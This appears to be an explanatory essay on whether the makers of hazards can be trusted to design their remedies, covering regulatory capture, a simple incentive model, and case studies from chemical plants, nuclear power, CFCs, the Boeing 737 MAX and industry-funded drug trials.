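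It also matters whom one counts as the cause. Homes and passenger cars make up 37 per cent of the American total. The rest comes from power stations, factories, freight and farms, which serve those same households less directly. In 2014 the geographer Richard Heede counted by seller instead, and traced 63 per cent of the world's industrial carbon dioxide and methane emissions since 1751 to the products of ninety coal, oil, gas and cement producers. Counting this way makes the problem look like the work of an industry rather than of everyone who burns fuel. Both methods are legitimate, since someone has to extract the fuel and someone has to burn it.

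### Those who could act have little reason to

Richard Lazarus gave the feature a different meaning in 2009. He wrote that the parties in the best position to address climate change had caused it and also had "the least immediate incentive to act" in the time available. *Wicked Problems*, a teaching text from eCampusOntario, reduces his version to the statement that those seeking to resolve the problem are also its cause. It omits both their power to address the problem and their lack of incentive to do so.

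The United States is a good example of what he meant. It has produced roughly a quarter of all the carbon dioxide that people have released from fossil fuels. It has the money and the engineers to cut its emissions quickly, but it can also cope with early warming much better than Bangladesh can. The countries with the strongest reason to act, such as low-lying island states, have almost no emissions to cut.

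Precommitment does little when those who cause a problem don't want to solve it. A smoker may pay someone to hide her cigarettes because she wants to stop, but a government that doesn't want to act won't restrict its own future choices. Others have to change its incentives, for example with taxes, liability, trade penalties or payments, or give the power to decide to someone who would act.

### The maker of the hazard offers the remedy

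The wording of Lazarus and of Levin and colleagues also allows a third claim, that whoever makes a hazard also supplies the remedies for it, though neither argued for it separately. Examples include the chemical company with its safety code, nuclear-armed states that negotiate arms control, and AI companies that study the safety of their own models. These makers put plenty of effort into remedies, but they may favor ones that leave their business intact, and outsiders may be unable to tell how much better the makers could have done. The response is to let other people propose remedies and check the results.

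A tax equal to the harm would face a different obstacle under each of the three claims. It would give the rich country the motive it lacks, if anyone had the power to levy it. It would also give the chemical company a motive, but the company may control the measurements that determine the amount. The commuters could vote for the tax in one election and repeal it in the next.

### How a firm's position shapes its remedy

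A firm or government that causes a problem can distort the solution through its incentives, its choice of remedy, its private knowledge, and its influence over how others define and measure the problem.

Suppose a factory causes harm worth 300 a year and bears a share *s* of that harm itself, through compensation, fines, lost customers or injuries to its own staff. If *s* is 1, the firm bears all the harm, and if *s* is 0, other people do. Even strict laws can leave *s* low, without any lobbying by the firm. For example, a firm with assets of 1,000 might have a 3 per cent chance each year of causing an accident that does 10,000 of damage. The expected harm is 300, but the firm cannot lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is 30 and *s* is 0.1. The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed this effect in the 1980s as the problem of the "judgment-proof" defendant, someone who cannot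 pay what a court would award.

The firm can choose one of two remedies. Halving the activity removes 150 of harm and costs the firm 50. An add-on, such as a filter, removes 60 and costs 5. Society gains 100 from halving and 55 from the add-on, so halving is better. The firm counts only its own share of the benefit but all of the cost, so halving is worth 150*s* − 50 to the firm and the add-on 60*s* − 5. It prefers halving only if

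150*s* − 50 > 60*s* − 5,

which means that *s* must exceed 0.5.

| Share of harm the firm bears | Halving is worth | Add-on is worth | The firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −42.5 | −2 | neither |
| 0.1 | −35 | +1 | add-on |
| 0.4 | +10 | +19 | add-on |
| 0.6 | +40 | +31 | halving |
| 1 | +100 | +55 | halving |

At 0.1, the firm offers the add-on sincerely, because it does reduce harm and is the best choice by the firm's own accounting. At 0.4, the firm would also gain from halving its activity, but would still prefer the add-on. Between 0.05 and 0.1, a little more public pressure turns a firm that does nothing into one that does something. This can look like a change of heart, but the pressure would have to rise five times further before the firm cut its activity.

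Letting the firm do both changes little. If the add-on always removes a fifth of the harm, a firm that has already installed it would halve its activity only if *s* were above about 0.42. The add-on also weakens the public case for halving. Only 240 of harm remains after it, so halving removes 120 and brings society a gain of 70, compared with 100 without the add-on.

### What only the firm knows

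Suppose an honest agency can order either remedy, but has to ask the firm what halving would cost. The true cost is 50. If the firm reports more than 95, the agency will follow the correct procedure, calculate that halving gains society less than the 55 it can get from the add-on, and order the add-on. At *s* = 0.1, this leaves the firm better off by 36 and society worse off by 45.

A firm may also know more about the hazard itself, because it runs the process every day and employs the people who would notice something wrong. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each worked out in 1981 why firms would disclose such knowledge if customers knew that every firm had tested its product and could prove the result. The firm with the safest product publishes its result. Customers then suspect the rest, so the next safest publishes too, and eventually only the worst has any reason to stay silent. But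 if a firm can plausibly say that it never tested its product, customers cannot infer much from its silence, and a firm that expects bad news has a reason not to test. An authority can deal with this by requiring the test, and preferably by choosing who carries it out.

### Who measures the harm

The fourth channel affects even an agency that knows all the costs. Suppose the agency's figures include only a fraction *m* of the harm, perhaps because it relies on accidents that the firm reports. It then values halving at 150*m* − 50 and the add-on at 60*m* − 5, which are the firm's formulas with *m* in place of *s*. An agency that counts 40 per cent of the harm therefore makes the same choice as a firm that bears 40 per cent of it, even though the agency wants only what is best for the public. A tax on measured harm has the same weakness. If the agency records 40 per cent of the harm and the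 firm pays in full for everything recorded, the firm bears a share of only 0.4.

The choice of unit can make the worse remedy look better as much as missing data can, without anyone falsifying anything. If the agency tracks harm per tonne of product, the add-on shows a 20 per cent improvement. Halving the activity shows no improvement, even though it halves total harm, because each remaining tonne does as much harm as before.

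Rittel and Webber had already noted that the explanation people choose for a wicked problem determines the remedy. Those who cause the problem often have the money to promote an explanation. In the mid-2000s, the oil company BP ran an advertising campaign that helped popularise the personal "carbon footprint" and invited people to calculate their own. The footprint is a real quantity that households can use to find savings. But its emphasis on everyone's contribution also suits an oil company, because it leads people to look for the cause at home.

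The same example shows why the commuters need a different remedy from the firm. A whole society bears all the harm it causes, so *s* is 1, and we can suppose that it measures the harm correctly. But it pays for either remedy now and enjoys the benefit next year, and it gives everything in the future a weight of only 0.4. Halving today is worth 0.4 × 150 − 50 = 10 and the add-on 0.4 × 60 − 5 = 19, so society fits the filter. If it waits until next year to act, the cost is in the future as well, and halving looks better than the add-on, by 40 to 22. Society therefore plans to halve next year, but when next year comes it chooses the add-on again. No fine or tax can make it bear more of the harm than it already does, so it has to hold itself to the plan.

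### Reasons to let the causer solve it

There are still strong reasons to involve the firm in the solution. It controls the source of the problem, so any remedy that acts there needs its cooperation. Its engineers know the process. It usually has money from the activity, and many people think it has a duty to repair the damage.

The polluter-pays principle puts the last of these into policy. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted a narrow form of it in 1972. Polluters would pay for the preventive measures that authorities required, mainly so that governments would not distort trade by subsidising their own industries. In the factory example, the authority would order the firm to halve its activity, and the firm would pay the 50. The remaining 150 of harm would still fall on other people. Lawyers and governments later widened the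 principle to cover such harm, which would raise the firm's bill to 200. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the UN's Earth Summit in 1992, says that the polluter should "in principle" bear the cost of pollution.

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should reduce the sum of the costs of accidents and the costs of avoiding them. Courts should therefore place liability on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, which may not be the polluter. If it would cost a factory 30 to stop polluting a river, and the town downstream 20 to clean its water, the town is the cheapest cost avoider. The two principles can still work together, because the factory can pay for the town's equipment.

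Two years later, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed a simpler test for courts. A court should hold liable the party in the best position to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and to act on the comparison. This answers the problem of private knowledge, because the court does not have to work out which precautions are worth taking. If the firm in the example bears the whole 300, it will choose to halve its activity, and no official needs to know that halving costs 50.

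However, the answer works only when *s* is close to 1. Calabresi and Hirschoff trusted the party who decides because it would also pay for a bad decision. A firm that can go bankrupt, or whose victims cannot prove what injured them, may have the knowledge Calabresi and Hirschoff were looking for and still choose the wrong remedy. A duty to pay also does not include a right to decide how much is due. For example, a driver who dents someone's car pays for the repair, but the garage estimates the damage.

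Keeping the causer out can also leave society worse off. If officials without the firm's expertise wrote rules so clumsy that halving cost 100 instead of 50, society would gain only 50 and would have done better to accept the add-on. In many cases it is sensible to let the firm design and pay for the remedy while someone else sets the target and measures the result. That requires an independent authority, which firms can also influence.

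### How an industry can acquire its regulator

The University of Chicago economist George Stigler gave the best-known account of that influence in 1971. He wrote in *The theory of economic regulation* that regulation, as a rule, "is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although nearly everyone now connects the two.

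Stigler started from the fact that a state, unlike a company, can force people to do things. An industry can use this power to obtain subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back rival products or fix prices. He thought most industries would prefer protection from competitors to cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it. American limits on oil imports, for instance, cost consumers about 5 billion dollars a year in higher prices, although a payment of 2.5 billion would have pleased the industry as much.

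Voters put up with this because the five-billion-dollar cost came to about 25 dollars for each American, which was hardly worth campaigning over, whereas an oil refiner could gain or lose millions. ProMarket (2021), a publication of the Chicago research centre named after Stigler, traces this part of the argument to the economist Mancur Olson, who explained why small groups organise more easily than large ones.

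Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states had set for lorries by the early 1930s, when road haulage was beginning to take business from the railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed a load of 14,000 pounds on a lorry that served a single railway station, but only 7,000 pounds on one that served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the states, limits were looser where farmers owned more lorries, where longer railway journeys made lorries less of a threat to the railways, and where the roads were better. A legislator who cared only about road damage would also have allowed heavier loads on better roads, so Stigler's evidence points to a mixture of private and public interests.

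Many economists who admire Stigler's article think he claimed too much. An anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's five main weaknesses, and ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) rejects the conclusion that regulation always does more damage than the problem it addresses. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman, who developed Stigler's theory, accepts that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still favour large companies. For example, an established drug company can much more easily afford the trials that American regulators require than a small one can.

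### A stricter test for capture

It is easy to accuse a regulator of capture after a disaster. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) complain that scholars and journalists often treat a plausible story as proof. Their favourite example is a letter that Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, wrote to a railway president in 1892. Olney advised him not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public demand for supervision of the railways, that this supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that the commission would favour the railways more as it grew older. Historians have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the outcome expected to happen.

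Carpenter and Moss also object to Stigler's method of inferring the purpose of a law from its effects. Every regulation makes some people richer and others poorer, so a scholar who looks for winners will find them whatever the legislators intended. For example, the economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to the American limits on cotton dust once they had complied. He concluded that the firms valued the rules as a barrier to new competitors. Carpenter and Moss reply that the rules could equally have lasted because Congress finds it hard to change anything, or because the public liked them.

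On their definition, an industry captures regulation when it steers the law or its application repeatedly away from the public interest and towards its own, and does so by its own intent and action. Someone who alleges capture therefore has to do three things:

1. State what the public interest requires, clearly enough that others could show the statement to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted.
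3. Show that the industry sought the change and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

The first step is difficult because people disagree about the public interest, as Rittel and Webber insisted. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests measuring the public interest by the statutes Congress has passed and asking whether the agency has departed from them. This works less well if the industry helped to write the statute. The third step is harder still. American airline regulation before 1978 is the closest Carpenter and Moss come to a proven case, and even there they doubt the evidence that the airlines caused the bias.

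They also distinguish degrees of capture. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would do better to abolish the rules or replace them entirely. In the factory example, suppose that *s* is 0.05, so the firm would do nothing unless required to. The firm persuades the agency to require the add-on instead of halving. Society gains 55 instead of 100, which is weak capture. If the rule also kept out new firms and so cost customers 70, society would lose 15 overall, and the capture would be strong. At *s* = 0.1, the firm would have installed the add-on anyway, so a rule requiring it would only satisfy the public, much as Olney foresaw.

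Carpenter and Moss acknowledge that their test will miss some real cases, because firms seldom leave proof of their intentions. They prefer that to the present habit of finding capture everywhere. Their standard seems right for a scholar who wants to blame an industry, but it is too narrow as a guide to the second feature. An agency that trusts a firm's cost estimates, or shares its way of measuring harm, can choose the wrong remedy even if nobody meant to mislead it. A government that wants to prevent this should not wait for evidence of intent.

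### Bootleggers and Baptists

Sometimes an industry asks for stricter regulation, and campaigners who have nothing to gain from it ask for the same rule. The economist Bruce Yandle described such alliances in 1983, when he was executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission. He called his theory "bootleggers and Baptists", after two groups that favored laws in some American states banning the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, were glad to have the legal shops closed for a day. The two groups could want the same law without meeting or liking each other.

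In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, written sixteen years later, Yandle says that each group supplies something the other lacks. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to vote for the rule, and the bootleggers spend some of their expected profits on getting it passed. The Baptists also monitor its enforcement, so the bootleggers don't have to.

The two groups' interests differ over the details of a rule. Bootleggers want a ban on Sunday sales but would oppose a ban on Sunday drinking, because their aim is to "limit competition, not intake". A practical test for a company that supports a safety rule is whether it would also support a version that reduced the harm equally well but gave it no advantage over its rivals.

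Yandle's best example is a rule that followed from the 1977 amendments to the American Clean Air Act. It required every new coal-fired power station to install scrubbers, expensive equipment that removes sulphur from the smoke, even if the station burned low-sulphur coal. Stations could have cut much of their sulphur by burning cleaner coal from the western states, but they had less reason to do so once they had to buy scrubbers anyway. Producers of high-sulphur coal in the east welcomed the rule, and so did most environmental groups. Scrubbers were an add-on like the filter in the factory example, but the law required them.

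Yandle favoured markets and courts over federal rules, and some of his claims are now dated. He asked whether anyone could think of a firm that had lobbied for more taxes. Several oil companies have since endorsed a carbon tax, although an undercover recording published in 2021 lends some support to his suspicion. In it, an ExxonMobil lobbyist said the company's support was a useful talking point because such a tax was unlikely to pass. Yandle also remarked that once people know the theory, they see bootleggers and Baptists everywhere. That is also a weakness of the theory because, as Carpenter and Moss pointed out, almost any rule will be profitable for somebody.

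A rule may still be a good one even if a company it restricts profits from it. In the early 1990s, restrictions to protect the northern spotted owl closed more than five million acres of federal forest in the Pacific Northwest to logging. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to restrict logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, but the shortage raised the price of the wood it could still sell. Its profits for the first quarter of 1992 rose by 81 per cent, while the owls' forest remained protected.

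Yandle regarded such profits mainly as grounds for suspicion, but he offered the theory to explain why some regulation lasts, and Levin and colleagues want policy that lasts. They advise governments to focus more on building coalitions for climate policy. Some members will join for the money, like the head of Enron's renewable energy business, who endorsed President Clinton's climate plan when it included $3.6 billion in tax credits for producing renewable energy. Such a company will press for the version of the policy that pays it most, but it will also defend the policy when a hostile government takes office.

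## What happened when industries managed their own hazards

A firm that bears only part of the harm it causes will probably take only the precautions that save it money. The American chemical industry is an unusually good test of this prediction, because many firms stayed out of its safety programme and the law required both members and non-members to report what they released. Nuclear power, refrigerants and aircraft have no such comparison group, so the evidence about them comes from trends, documents and official inquiries.

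### Chemical plants inside and outside Responsible Care

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most Americans did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so the accident hurt firms that had nothing to do with it. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. In 1989 the industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, made all its members adopt a programme called Responsible Care.

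The programme's six codes contained more than a hundred management practices. They required a firm to have a procedure for reducing waste but let it choose how much to cut, and a firm could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each firm's chief executive signed an annual self-assessment. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel firms that ignored the codes, but it expelled none in its first decade.

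In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members with non-members across 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register to which American plants must report their toxic emissions. Of the 246 chemicals they included, they gave more weight to those for which a smaller spill counts as an emergency. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

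The firms that joined were larger and better known, and they were dirtier than their size and trade would predict. After 1990 they also improved more slowly than the firms outside. That difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each plant only with itself over time, but this comparison relies on firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. Toxicity-weighted emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members continued at roughly their old pace. Members may have looked dirtier at the start because they reported more carefully, so the safest conclusion is that the programme brought no visible benefit, rather than that it did harm.

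A firm that expects trouble cutting its pollution may join a self-regulation programme for advice or to deflect criticism, and the programme will then seem to have made the firm's pollution worse. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to remove this bias. They reasoned that a company such as Dow might join because regulators were pressing its plant in New Jersey. That would bring Dow's Louisiana plant into the programme too, but the pressure in New Jersey would not directly affect how much the Louisiana plant polluted. They could then compare plants that were in the programme because of pressure on their company's other plants with similar plants outside it.

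In the final version, published in 2013, they covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. Pollution at the average plant was falling by 4 per cent a year, so this is about four years of lost progress. The exact figure is uncertain, because an earlier draft with fewer plants found no average effect in most of its calculations and an increase of 7 to 9 per cent in a few. The estimate would also be wrong if firms moved dirty production from the New Jersey plant to the Louisiana one. But the two pairs of researchers used different methods, and neither found any sign that members cut pollution faster.

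Membership seems to have had the opposite effect on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, examined 304 serious accidents at 2,963 plants over the same years. They estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every hundred member plants, a fall of 69 per cent. The result is significant only at the 10 per cent level, and it depends heavily on the model. Members had more accidents than non-members, 1.59 a year per hundred plants against 1.12, so the 69 per cent estimate is right only if members would otherwise have had 4.3. A simpler method, which matched similar plants, gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents a year per hundred plants.

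If the contrast is real, the paper's explanation is plausible. An accident costs the firm money in damages, insurance and lost production, and a manager can prevent many accidents by paying attention. Cutting toxic emissions usually means rebuilding equipment, and much of the benefit goes to the neighbours. In the terms of the factory example, the firm's share of the harm, *s*, is much higher for an explosion than for a legal emission.

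Critics had long argued that the programme needed outside checks. In 1992 a campaign group telephoned 192 member plants and asked nine questions that the codes obliged them to answer. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that only 58 per cent responded, and 17 per cent of those answered all nine. The industry responded to King and Lenox's findings by pointing to reforms already under way (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005, every member had to be certified by an independent auditor. King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that a government report credited his and Lenox's research with directly helping the programme achieve its promise.

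The audits seem to have made little difference. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on members' emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no discernible effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. These results weaken the case that self-regulation fails for lack of verification. However, the auditors were certifying management practices, and a company can follow its procedures perfectly while working towards a modest target that it set itself.

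The industry has continued to resist binding rules on the same emissions. In 2025 the American Chemistry Council and a refiners' association asked for a blanket exemption from a new federal limit on toxic air pollutants, and President Trump exempted dozens of chemical plants for two years.

### Hostages of each other

Half of the reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted in March 1979. Little radiation escaped, but the owners of other reactors understood that a second accident anywhere could close all their reactors. By the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every American utility that ran or was building a reactor had joined by the end of 1980. Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, told his fellow executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". Rees took the title of *Hostages of Each Other*,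 the standard account of INPO's early years, from this remark, which Taylor and Wolak (2012) also quote in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk in the Financial Services*.

Under U.S. federal law, if an accident at a nuclear plant does more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, the owner of every other reactor has to contribute. The maximum contribution is now more than 150 million dollars per reactor.

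INPO inspects each site about every two years. A team has around twenty members, of whom a third work for INPO, a third are on loan from utilities for a year or two, and a third come from other companies just for that inspection. They spend two weeks studying the plant's records and two weeks on site. The visitors can recognise a badly run control room because they run control rooms themselves, which greatly reduces the problem of private knowledge.

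INPO grades each plant, and the chief executives learn one another's grades. The grade also affects how much the plant pays the industry's mutual insurer. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, INPO in its first fifteen years persuaded several companies to shut plants or delay opening them until they had dealt with particular safety problems.

INPO has no legal power to do this, as congressional auditors noted in GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991). That power belongs to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". At Peach Bottom, also in Pennsylvania, INPO criticised the management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty. Early the next year, with the reactors still idle, INPO told the owner's directors that the company's leadership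 was at fault, and the two top executives soon left. The directors acted on INPO's criticism only once the shutdown was costing them money.

Plants have improved greatly since then. According to figures presented at CSIS, a Washington think tank, a typical plant in the 1980s had seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year, and thirty years later it had none. Workers' exposure to radiation fell to a sixth of its former level. Plants' output rose from 63 per cent of the maximum possible to 91 per cent.

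It is much harder to say how much of this INPO caused. Every utility joined within about a year, so nobody can compare members with non-members. The NRC also began to watch plants much more closely after Three Mile Island, as David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell observed, so tougher government inspection began at about the same time as INPO. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), a report by the industry's lobbying body, NEI, credits INPO, the utilities' own efforts and a strong regulator. Output is also a poor measure of safety, because plants have commercial reasons to run for longer. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that deregulation and the consolidation of ownership were associated with a rise of about 10 per cent in operating performance.

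The absence of another meltdown is also weaker evidence than it seems. American reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island. If nobody had improved anything and the risk of a meltdown had stayed at one in 3,000 per reactor-year, the chance of no meltdown in that time would still be *e*^(−4500/3000), or about 22 per cent.

The industry has also had near misses. In 2001 NRC inspectors worried about corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and prepared an order to shut it down, but senior officials held off, partly to spare the company's finances. A few months later workers found that corrosive fluid had eaten a football-sized hole into the steel of the reactor vessel, as SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules* recounts. Lochbaum (2008), an engineer and critic of the industry, argued that INPO had failed before the NRC did. INPO's standards are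 stricter than the NRC's, so a plant that falls below the legal minimum must already have fallen below INPO's, and INPO should have intervened then.

INPO probably did make reactors safer, since its inspectors identified many dangerous practices and the routine indicators improved greatly. But it has always worked alongside a government regulator, the NRC. Ellis, a retired admiral who used to run INPO, described self-regulation as "not perfect and not sufficient". INPO and the NRC remain close, and jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) for an international safety convention. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules and to decide applications for new reactors within eighteen months. If that makes the NRC slower to close a badly run plant, it may become clear over the next decade how much INPO's authority depended on the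 NRC.

### Why DuPont changed sides

DuPont was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that shields life from ultraviolet light. DuPont disputed the theory, but promised in newspaper advertisements that it would stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. It also began looking for substitutes. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. Around 1980, when further regulation looked unlikely, DuPont wound down its search for substitutes.

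In 1986 DuPont came out in favour of an international limit on CFCs and restarted its research on substitutes, which it said could be ready in about five years if regulation made them worth producing. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 committed governments to halving production by the end of the 1990s, but DuPont still resisted a complete ban. When three American senators reminded it of its old promise in early 1988, its chairman replied that the science did not justify such drastic cuts. Within a month, a NASA panel reported that ozone had already fallen over much of the northern hemisphere, and days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

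British scientists found the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and an environmental group's lawsuit forced the American government to set a date for deciding on new rules. By then DuPont expected some regulation, and it preferred a treaty because an American law would have restricted DuPont but not its European competitors.

European negotiators suspected at the time that DuPont was hiding a substitute for CFCs. Historians have found little sign of that, but they disagree about how large a part profit played. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that DuPont saw an opportunity. CFCs were a cheap commodity that brought in about 2 per cent of its sales, and a ban would push customers towards more expensive chemicals that few other firms could make. Edward Parson, in his 2003 history *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, gave profit a smaller part. In his account, there was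 no technical breakthrough before the treaty, and rapid progress came afterwards, once firms knew they had to find alternatives.

These accounts are more compatible than they seem. Nobody would pay several times as much for a new refrigerant while the old one was legal, so the new one could become profitable only after governments restricted the old one. DuPont stopped its research when the threat of regulation receded and resumed it when the threat returned, which fits both accounts. But the prospect of profit probably would not have changed the company's position in 1988 without the new measurements.

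The replacement chemicals also served DuPont's interests. Its main replacement refrigerant for car air conditioners, HFC-134a, doesn't damage the ozone layer but traps over a thousand times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide, and governments agreed in 2016 to phase such gases down. Many electronics companies had meanwhile found that they could clean circuit boards with water or not clean them at all. Chemical companies had little reason to suggest either option.

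The treaty has worked. Peidong Wang, Susan Solomon and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025, with high confidence, that Antarctic ozone is recovering because these chemicals have declined. Outside measurement is still needed. In 2018 American government scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Measurements from stations in Korea and Japan showed that much of the increase came from eastern China, and emissions fell again after this became public.

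### Boeing's engineers on the government's behalf

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that a new airliner is safe, but it has never had enough engineers to check every part. It therefore authorises the manufacturer's employees to approve much of the design on its behalf. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told Congress that the agency would need about 10,000 more staff to do all the work itself. The FAA has delegated work in this way for decades, and for most of that time flying became far safer. Between 1955 and 1991 the number of flights grew at least tenfold, while major accidents fell from about fourteen a year to four or five.

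In 2009, the FAA changed how it delegated work to Boeing. Until then, the FAA had appointed Boeing's representatives itself, and they reported to FAA specialists. Under the new system, Boeing chose and managed them in a unit of about 1,500 employees. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw the unit.

Boeing developed the 737 MAX in a hurry to compete with a new Airbus model. The plane's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which relied on one sensor at a time and could push the nose down without the pilot's command. Wrong sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

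The House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that Boeing had assumed pilots would recognise and correct an MCAS failure within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the agency. Boeing also persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. It badly wanted to avoid extra simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of a million dollars per aircraft if regulators required any.

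In a 2016 survey inside Boeing, 39 per cent of the authorised employees who responded said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also blamed the FAA, whose managers had sided with Boeing against their own specialists on other safety questions. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that an uncorrected MAX fleet might suffer fifteen more fatal accidents over its lifetime, but it let the planes keep flying.

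Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the aircraft had met the rules, which the committee took as evidence that the system was broken. A law passed that December gave the FAA more say over who represents it and prohibited managers from interfering with those representatives. After a panel blew out of a MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA limited production. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing sign off some finished aircraft again, alternating weeks with government inspectors. This is a cautious way to restore trust, and it gives the FAA a regular comparison between the company's inspections and its own, which it lacked before 2018.

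### When producers pay for the research

The makers of a new drug have to test it themselves before they can sell it. In a 2017 review for the Cochrane Collaboration, which assesses medical evidence, Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers that had compared drug and device studies by source of funding. Studies paid for by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report favourable results on how well the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. The estimate for harmful side effects was too imprecise to show whether the two groups differed.

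The industry's studies were at least as good as the others on the usual checks for bias, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which drug. But a sponsor can still influence the result, for example by choosing a weak competitor or giving that competitor at the wrong dose. In 2006, Stephan Heres and colleagues reviewed trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs directly with each other. In 90 per cent of the trials paid for by a manufacturer, the overall result favoured the sponsor's drug. Different trials could therefore find one drug better than a second, the second better than a third, and the third better than the first.

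Companies can also leave unfavorable results unpublished. Erick Turner and colleagues compared American regulators' records of 74 antidepressant trials with what appeared in journals. Regulators considered 38 of the trials positive, and all but one of these were published. Of the other 36, only three were published as negative results, 22 were not published, and 11 were published as though they had succeeded.

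In 2024 the economist Tamar Oostrom examined trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics that compared exactly the same drugs but had different sponsors. A drug looked about 36 per cent more effective when its own maker had paid for the trial. Companies may fund trials of drugs that they rightly expect to work, but that cannot explain the gap, since the drug was the same. Oostrom attributed a good part of the gap to unpublished results.

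Public funding alone does not solve the problem. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large heart trials funded by the American government. Before 2000, when researchers did not have to register their main outcome in advance, 17 of 30 trials reported a benefit. After that, 2 of 25 did. Registration makes it harder for any researcher, sponsored or not, to choose a trial's main outcome afterwards. Without such rules, correction can be very slow. Late in 2025, a toxicology journal retracted an influential review from 2000 that had found the weedkiller glyphosate safe. The journal cited evidence that employees of Monsanto, which sold glyphosate, had secretly helped to write the review.

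### Five conditions compared

The cases differ in whether an outsider could punish the firm, whether an independent party measured the harm, whether one firm's failure hurt the others, whether a substitute existed, and whether firms expected a law if they did nothing.

| | Responsible Care | INPO | DuPont and CFCs | Boeing 737 MAX | Drug trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside sanction | Weak | Closure by the NRC, higher premiums | National law, trade limits | Available, seldom used | Refusal to approve the drug |
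| Independent measurement | Own reports to a public register | Peers and NRC inspectors | Government and university scientists | Mostly Boeing's employees | Regulators see more than doctors do |
| Shared losses | Reputation | Very strong | All CFC makers | Weak, Airbus gained | Weak |
| Substitute | Varied | Other sources of electricity | Within a few years | Second sensor, more training | Publicly funded trials |
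| Threat of law | Moderate | Strong | Strong | Weak | Moderate |
| Outcome | No faster cut in pollution, perhaps fewer accidents | Probably safer | Production ended | Two crashes | Results favour the sponsor |

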